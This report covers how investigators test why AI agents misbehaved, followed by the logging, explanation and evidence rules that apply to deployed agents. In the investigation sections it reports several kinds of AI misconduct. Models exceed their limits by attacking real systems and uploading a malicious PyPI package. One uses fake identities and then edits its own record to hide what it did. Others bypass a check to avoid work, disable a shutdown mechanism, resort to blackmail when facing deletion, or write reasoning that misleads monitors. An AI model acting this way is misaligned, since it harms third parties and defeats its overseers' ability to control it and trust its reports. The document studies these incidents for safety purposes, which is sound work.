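FINOS acknowledges that hidden reasoning limits what firms can record under its upper tiers. Firms whose provider withholds the chain of thought cannot fully meet Tier 3. They can still make the agent write a reason before each call, but they cannot compare that reason with the withheld reasoning.

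The order of the tiers is open to question. FINOS lists tamper-evident storage only at Tier 3, after the agent's reasons, although the tests described earlier suggest that protecting a log adds little delay. An organisation with a limited budget might do better to protect a complete Tier 1 record first, because the agent's reasons are much more useful when investigators can check them against a reliable record.

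## Testing why an agent acted

Investigators can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the agent still acts the same way. If Replit's agent deleted the database because its queries had come back empty, it should delete the database less often when the queries return normal results. Investigators may get the idea for the experiment from the agent's own explanation, but the result doesn't depend on whether the agent was honest.

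The main technique is resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with an edit.

### Explanations that predict different actions

Suppose the repository assistant has copied private text into a public repository, and its transcript shows that it had just read an issue containing a planted instruction to do so. The instruction is the most obvious explanation, but the user's request may have been loose enough to seem to allow the copying, or the model may have confused two repositories with similar names. To choose between these explanations, investigators need edits whose results would differ depending on which one is right.

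| Edit to the transcript | If the planted instruction caused the copying | If the loose request did | If the similar names did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the planted instruction with a harmless sentence | Copying stops | Copying continues | Copying continues |
| Limit the user's request to issue titles | Copying continues | Copying stops | Copying continues |
| Give the private repository a very different name | Copying continues | Copying continues | Copying stops |

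Causes often combine, so several edits may each reduce the copying without ending it.

The investigators rerun the model many times from a point shortly before the copying, with and without each edit. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate suspicious behaviour by AI models, notes that this requires at least the saved message history and snapshots of the files. Outside services may have changed since, so another language model may have to supply plausible tool outputs. Simulating the outputs also prevents the model from repeating the damage.

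An edit can affect behaviour in ways the investigators did not intend, so they also need a control. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model backed away from an attack in 5.5% of runs from the unedited transcript. When a neutral statement was added to its reasoning, this rose to 14%. Some of the increase may be chance, but an investigator who tested only a meaningful statement could have attributed an effect to its content that any added text would have had.

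### How many runs a comparison needs

If an agent takes an action in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the assistant copies the private text in 18 of 40 unedited runs, or 45%. The standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 60%. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table gives hypothetical results for two of the edits.

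| Transcript | Runs with copying | Rate | Fall in rate | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18 of 40 | 45% | | |
| Planted instruction replaced | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 42.5 points | 8 points |
| Private repository renamed | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 7.5 points | 11 points |

The planted instruction clearly mattered, since the fall is about five times its standard error. The result for renaming is inconclusive, because a fall of 7.5 points could easily be chance, but the true effect could also be a fall of nearly 30 points. The investigators would need about 340 runs of each version for a 7.5-point fall to be twice its standard error. They should therefore be careful about concluding from a small experiment that something had no effect.

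More runs reduce only the error due to chance. All of these runs start from the same transcript, so they show what the assistant does in that situation and may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Another model, the grader, usually has to classify the results, and it can make mistakes. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in single rates, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

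### Bad actions with innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation "model forensics" and summarises a paper on it. The post counts a bad action as misalignment if the AI system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising it.

An agent's reason for acting affects the remedy. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

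The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers inserted defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, though its behaviour looked like deception. In another, while solving mathematics problems, models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

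Editing a prompt can also show that a motive matters less than it seemed to. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a scenario where it faced deletion. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone.

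These cases are a good reason not to infer a motive from a single action. They don't show how often bad actions have innocent explanations, because they were selected to make this point. Some are also less innocent than others. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that its users would not have endorsed, which the post attributes to the model being too eager to finish the task. Anthropic now cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier and milder form of the misalignment in its 2026 incidents.

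This is difficult partly because recklessness fits neither of the post's categories well. A model that never checks whether its target is real may not know that it is violating anyone's intent, but calling its behavior a "mistake" seems too mild.

### An agent that avoided tedious work

The post also describes a complete investigation. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a small file, which means saving it to the project's history. The check blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors of the kind it detects. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions to get around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs, often remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

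The researchers tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it would break the instructions less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood, it would sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

They then looked for signs that the model knew its developers would disapprove of its cheating. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to choose a narrower review after cheating if it knew this. It showed no tendency to choose narrower reviews after cheating.

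The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. The evidence for laziness is stronger because the researchers predicted a change and then observed it. The cover-up test is weaker evidence because it found nothing, and a model could fail to hide its work for other reasons, such as suspecting a test or not understanding what the choice of review meant.

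"Laziness" also has a limited meaning here. In the post, a motivation is a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many contexts, so a model can be lazy in this sense without feeling reluctant.

### The simulation claim in the PyPI incident

In one of the security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Relying on this reasoning, Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The company withdrew that inference in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

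The July and September explanations make different predictions. If the model had made an honest mistake, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. If it was inclined to continue regardless, the same evidence might have changed what it wrote but had little effect on what it did.

Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise such evidence. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it suggested a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation for 72% of them and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

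This comparison probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the model in the incident was working on a task. That model also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions said it had no internet access.

But that reason should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose the model started 95% sure that the internet was simulated, or odds of 19 to 1, and each new output was twice as likely if the internet was real as if it was simulated. After five such outputs, the odds would be 32 to 19 in favour of the real internet. This calculation overstates the evidence because it assumes that the outputs are independent, when a very good replica would produce all of them. Even so, the run lasted for more than 1,800 actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

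Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

Acknowledgement jumped from near zero to about 40% after the host software compacted the transcript for the second time, replacing its earlier part with a summary to save space. The jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how the text it was given presented the situation, since it seems unlikely that the model had just learned something new about the internet.

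### What changed the model's actions

At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, Anthropic then added cues that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and resampled the model's actions. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

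This result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, because the model noticed the evidence and usually wrote it down, but did not act on it. The result doesn't establish that the model believed the internet was real. A model that thought there was a 20% chance the internet was real might write that it "may" be real and carry on. Carrying on would still be reckless, given what the package could do to other people's computers.

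A more explicit statement had a much larger effect. When researchers added one line to a tool output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model was not simply indifferent to whether its targets were real. But the line may have worked partly as a hint about the rules, since saying that a system is not a replica suggests that the exercise does not cover it.

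The timing of an instruction also mattered. At various points before a harmful action, researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue in the same direction. An immediate reminder made the model appear to respect limits on its task, but the earliest reminder was much less effective, so testing only one of them would have misled investigators. The result suggests that a rule stated once may become less effective within a few steps, so organisations using agents should also enforce it with software outside the model.

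These experiments started partway through the incident, so the transcript already included everything the model had done up to that point. Anthropic notes that some of the misbehaviour may have come from the model continuing that earlier pattern. The results are therefore better evidence about why the attack continued than about why it began.

The edits also don't show where the tendency came from. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single root cause. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in a few per cent of training episodes, but these did not become more common during training. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which may explain some of the improvement in newer models.

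### Different causes in two similar attacks

The same kinds of edit had different effects on Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model openly described the company's website as real. When asked, it said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to access the system.

| Edit | Only read from the site | Wrote to it, scanned it or tried to bypass its login | Total |
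|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's percentages are consistent with 48 runs per condition. The notice reduced the total by about 46 percentage points, and with 48 runs per condition the standard error would be 9 points, which would make this strong evidence that authorisation mattered. The business record's effect was 2 points, with a standard error of nearly 10 on the same assumption, so a moderate effect is still possible. But the model already described the site as real, so there was little reason to expect one.

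In a third incident, an internal research model went looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. Its inability to quit was therefore probably an important cause of the attack.

All three models broke into systems they had no right to enter, and the experiments suggest a different precaution for each. Opus 4.7 needed clearer limits on what it could access, and the research model needed a way to stop. Mythos 5 needed a limit that would hold even when its reasoning favored crossing it.

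### What internal activity adds

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs of doubt in the models' internal activity, the numbers a model calculates while producing text. These tools don't rely on the model's own explanations. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the activity into a paragraph describing it. The *template lens* compares the activity with the average pattern that precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

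In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected activity associated with uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control. There was a similar hint in the autoencoder's descriptions. Of 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had a description that included a claim that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such claim.

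These descriptions can be wrong, because an autoencoder writes fluent text whether or not the activity contains what it describes, much as a model can produce a plausible but false reason for its own action. To interpret the 19%, investigators would want to know how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when the environment is simulated. If it did so in 15% of those cases, the finding would mean very little.

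Even an accurate description may be ambiguous. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by calling its actions harmless, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) came with repeated descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". These could mean that the model wanted to continue and was looking for an excuse. Anthropic points out that they may instead just summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that would let it continue.

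For the internal research model, Anthropic found rationalisation signals in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not proceed against a real target but continued anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This contrast makes a general tendency to report rationalisation less likely, though 10 answers are not many.

Anthropic treats all these results as weak evidence, partly because the autoencoder can produce false details and the template lens gives only single-word scores. It trusts a finding more when both tools indicate similar concepts. The tools seem most useful for suggesting what to test next. An organisation that rents a model usually can't see its internal activity, so it would depend on the developer to run these tools.

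### AISI's replays of its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run similar experiments on an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

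AISI was more careful than Anthropic about the agent's beliefs, saying in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. The agent's reasoning was mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", although it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

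In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited a summary of the run from just before the model submitted its code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

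After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, so the prohibition clearly helped but was not reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would normally come from the user or the operator instead of a summary, and the model might give them more weight there.

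The two investigations largely agree. In both, evidence that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, and explicit instructions had a larger effect on its actions. They appear to differ on whether a plain statement of the facts is enough. Anthropic's single line stopped the original attack, while AISI's 16 edits did not. This may be because Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work. That would fit the momentum effect, but the tasks also differed, and neither group tested this explanation directly.

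Five of the other six models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. They often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

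This gap doesn't prove that a model knew it was doing harm while it attacked, because the question may have made it consider possible harm it would otherwise have ignored. In 43% to 89% of attacking runs, depending on the model, the reasoning never explicitly considered harm to real people or systems. But Anthropic's follow-up questions give some reason to doubt that inattention is the whole explanation. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time and withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

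### Evidence of motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave arguments that the researchers considered invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human developers keep such a file.

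The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. Since some of those models are less capable, a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Every invalid argument also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real, so a model that concluded this would have had good arguments and less need for bad ones. A stronger test would give the model a task it can finish only if the people involved are real, in an environment where they are plainly simulated. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments that they were real, its reasoning would seem to depend on what the task required. If it still favoured the view that they were simulated, it may just have a general tendency to think it is in a simulation.

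Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic tested this on the transcript of the PyPI incident. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An organisation could run a monitor with and without the reasoning and look closely at actions where the verdicts differ.

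### Why newer models attack less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October as AISI's findings. The two groups shared transcripts and discussed their results, but conducted their analyses independently. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both groups found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they are better at recognising a test.

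Awareness of testing is a plausible explanation for the differences AISI found between models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with at most 1% for Opus 5 and later Claude models. But Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better alignment. Researchers could remove the details that reveal the test and see whether the attack rate rises, but this would be difficult because the models may notice clues that the researchers miss.

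A low attack rate can also be misleading if a model holds back only because the attack is impractical. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but in its reasoning it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. Opus 5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. If the stated reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often and have little effect on Opus 5. AISI has not reported that experiment, but it would be a good test of whether the models' stated reasons affect their behavior.

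Some models notice when a test is simulated. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If a model attacks people it rightly considers fictional, the attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because models have also described real environments as simulated.

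### From causes to beliefs and intent

Resampling can provide good evidence about causes because a causal claim predicts what would happen under different conditions, and investigators can create those conditions. A claim about belief is harder to test. If Mythos 5 had believed that its targets were real, this should have affected its reasoning, answers and actions consistently, but in these experiments the three were often inconsistent with one another.

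At least three explanations fit most of the results. The model may have known that its targets were real and made excuses. It may never have decided whether they were real, because the task gave it no reason to. Or it may have had no single belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises this last possibility, noting that one part of a model's processing could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. It would then be a mistake to ask which was the model's real view.

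Attempts to hide an action are better evidence of intent than statements about it, but they can also be ambiguous. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This shows that the agent meant to mislead readers, but a model that believed the developers were simulated might have done the same. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

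Whether a model is reckless or deceptive still matters, because a deceptive model may behave well until it finds a way around the precautions. But an organisation can often test a precaution without first knowing what the model intended. Anthropic did this with the automated check from Claude Code, which would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and 55% of Opus 4.7's during its attack. In a limited number of resampled runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the check also blocked.

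## What laws, courts and sector regulators require

Even an organisation with an effective precaution may have to answer to others for what its agent did. A regulator may ask for records, an auditor for the name of whoever checked the agent's access, an applicant for the reason they were refused, and a court for proof. These duties require different evidence, so meeting one does little to ensure that the organisation can meet the others.

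Few of the rules mention agents. Most cover lending, medicine, personal data or AI in general, and still apply when an agent does the work. Hardly any would cover the repository assistant, so most examples below concern agents that help a lender deal with its customers.

### Records

The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or help to choose whom to hire. Three articles divide the work:

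- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- *Article 19* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs under its own control.

Providers and deployers must each keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

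The Act leaves the content of the logs fairly open. They have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so the provider of a lending agent has to decide which fields to log. Logs from the biometric systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

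A good log of inputs, tool calls and results could therefore satisfy Article 12 without including the model's stated reasoning. The article doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident, though a separate article on cybersecurity may give a provider reason to make it so. An explanation the agent writes after a complaint would not satisfy Article 12, because it is not an automatic record of events.

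The phrase "under their control" could be a problem for a lender that rents its agent. The lender may control the gateway's log while the model's provider holds the transcript or keeps none. The lender's duty may not extend to records it never had, so its contract with the provider should specify which records each of them keeps.

Many older documents give the wrong date for these duties because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three logging articles.

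| Kind of high-risk system | Original date for logging duties | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit assessment and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amended *Article 113* sets the first of the current application dates. A European lender therefore has no duty yet under the AI Act to log its agent's work, although financial or data protection law may already require records.

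A general-purpose agent can also fall under these rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidance for companies that offer agentic platforms. Under the draft, these companies should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. If they don't, their platforms may count as high-risk.

The European minimum of six months may also be too short. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and any statement of reasons for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision.

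Medical regulation can be stricter about how a log works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule, Part 11, on electronic records that drug and device companies must keep. It calls for "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of entries and actions that create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide what the record contained before. The FDA said in 2003 that it would not strictly enforce some of Part 11's requirements, including the one on audit trails, but companies still have to meet the record-keeping rules that apply to their particular products.

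Part 11 refers to "operator" entries, and its drafters in the 1990s had people in mind. If an agent edits a trial record using a researcher's login, the trail may attribute the change to the researcher, which would mislead an inspector even though the entry has the right form. Giving the agent its own identity would largely avoid this.

### Reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank financial companies, including lenders, to review access controls periodically and to limit authorised users to the customer information they need for their duties. Like NIST's catalogue of controls, it sets no fixed interval for these reviews. The rule defines authorised users as people, so it is not entirely clear how it applies to an agent with its own account.

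Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a review of this kind for a group of agents they helped deploy. The agents checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. Before the deployment, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Afterwards, about four in five cases finished on the same day, and people reviewed the rest within a week.

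One agent directed the others and called tools that fetched credit bureau data, verified documents, looked up the institution's policies and checked bank transfers. The institution's identity system had no process for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so staff gave the agents general service accounts with far more permissions than any single case required.

Reviewers then looked for the job that justified each permission, as they would for an employee, and found none for some permissions. These unused permissions were an audit finding even though nobody had misused the tools and no attack had taken place.

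The reviewers were asking what the agents could do, so a year of logs showing no problems would not have answered that finding. The institution needed a list of the agents' permissions, a current reason for each one, and a dated decision to keep or remove it, made by someone with the authority to do so. Where it had removed a permission, a failed test call would be good evidence that the removal had worked.

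Guda and colleagues argue that an agent with tools its instructions don't cover would already breach Article 26 of the AI Act. This seems too strong, because Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, and excess access would clearly breach it only if those instructions restricted access. The case also comes from a single institution, and its audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how seriously the auditors took the finding.

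Internal audit found two other problems in the same system. The first was that the tool logs did not include case numbers, so someone starting from a refused applicant could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the refusal. The institution fixed this by requiring every tool call to include the case number, which meant changing and retesting every tool.

The second was an out-of-date policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had approved the new document for the agents to use. The agents kept applying the old policy and asked some customers for checks they no longer needed. A review of permissions alone would have missed this, because the agents were using permitted tools to follow the wrong rule.

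Guda and colleagues suggest having software check that a case's record is complete before the system issues a decision, and send the case to a person if anything is missing. They prove that the check works under certain assumptions. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that every tool call goes through the gateway that writes the log. They acknowledge that a decision can be wrong even when its record is complete.

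Financial regulators have so far given little binding guidance specific to AI agents. FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, covered agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, which Guda and colleagues say was the first in the series to treat them as a distinct category. The report suggests guardrails that restrict what agents do, and it holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. Guda and colleagues call the guardrails mandatory, but FINRA states that its annual reports create no new legal requirements. FINRA's existing rule on supervision does bind brokers, so a broker would need evidence that somebody supervised the agent.

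US bank regulators have left a larger gap. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their main guidance on managing model risk with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems, which gives them freedom but makes it harder to know in advance whether an examiner will accept their reviews.

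The FDA has a more developed approach to a change of model, one of the events that should trigger a review. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time.

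For a change within the plan, the company needs results from running the promised tests on the new version, and can't substitute the old version's clean record. The guidance applies only to medical devices, so it normally wouldn't cover an agent that books hospital appointments. But a lender could use the same approach by agreeing in advance which tests a new model must pass before it takes over an agent's permissions.

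### Reasons for a decision

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the current regulation, issued a circular in 2023 warning lenders that use AI not to choose reasons from its sample form unless they were the real reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025. Guda and colleagues point out that the withdrawal didn't change the regulation, and that amendments in force since 21 July 2026 didn't change the requirement either. Those amendments did remove the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged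 a protected group.

When a lender uses a points system to refuse someone a loan, the commentary accepts several ways of picking the principal reasons for the refusal. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 8 | 20 | 12 |
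| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Recent missed payments | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Total | 45 | 60 | 15 |

The lender would give debt relative to income as the main reason and probably length of credit history as the second. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. These reasons come from the decision criteria, and they are accurate because an ordinary program added up the points.

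Now suppose the lender replaces the points system with an agent that reads the whole application and decides for itself. It refuses the same applicant and writes that their debt is too high for their income. That may be true of the applicant without being what led to the refusal. The lender could investigate by resampling, as described in the previous section. Here are some hypothetical results:

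| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 |
| Debt reduced to the lender's usual limit | 80 |
| Self-employment replaced by a salaried job with the same income | 25 |

Debt may have mattered a little, since the 10-point fall is about twice its standard error. Self-employment mattered far more, but the agent never mentioned it. A notice that gave only debt as the reason would be specific and easy to understand, but probably inaccurate. The lender would have to disclose employment type as a reason or stop the agent from using it. If the unmentioned factor were marital status, the refusal itself could be illegal.

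A full account of the model's internal causes would trace how the word "self-employed" changed the model's activity and made a refusal more likely. Regulation B requires the factors that actually affected the decision. It doesn't require this internal account, which an applicant couldn't use. So neither the agent's own explanation nor a description of its internal activity is enough by itself.

Resampling comes closer, but it has limits as legal evidence. It shows how an input changes the agent's rate of refusal, but not what happened in the single run that produced this refusal. The agent would also have approved the unchanged application 10 times in 100, so chance is part of the explanation, and no sample form includes it. Repeating 300 runs for every refusal would also be expensive.

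It would usually be simpler to have the agent collect the figures and an ordinary program apply the criteria. The reasons would then be accurate as long as the figures were, and the lender could check the figures against the documents.

European law takes a similar position on a different legal basis. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked.

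The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

That is a causal claim that a lender can test. In the example above, "a salaried applicant with the same income would probably have been accepted" is the kind of explanation the Court had in mind, and the resampling results support it. An applicant who acted on the agent's remark about debt would have paid off loans for little benefit.

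A company can't refuse such a request just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A lender that rents a model may have trouble doing this if its supplier won't share the information.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but a business can't always avoid it by buying a score from another company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

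Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which also applies when a human makes the final decision. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

To explain the system's role, a lender needs records of what the agent recommended and how the human responded. A general explanation of how such systems work would not meet this duty. If an employee approved 400 recommendations in an afternoon, the log may be evidence against a claim that the agent merely assisted.

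It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments did not postpone it, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems don't apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A cautious lender would prepare explanations now, since the GDPR may require much the same anyway.

### Proof in a US court

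A record that satisfies a regulator may still have to meet a court's rules of evidence. US federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. A party that offers a computer record usually has to either show, under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that the system "produces an accurate result" or supply a certificate from a qualified person. A gateway's log fits these requirements quite well because an engineer can explain how the gateway records each call.

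When an expert witness gives an opinion, such as that two signatures match, Rule 702 requires reliable methods. If an AI system reaches that conclusion instead, a party might avoid this requirement by having a technician run the system and read out its answer.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has been working on a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft, open for comment from August 2025, applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Most commenters thought that term too broad, so the May 2026 revision refers to products of artificial intelligence instead. The party offering such evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

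The draft is not close to becoming law. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised version for comment. In June, its parent committee sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that experts were due to discuss the rule on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

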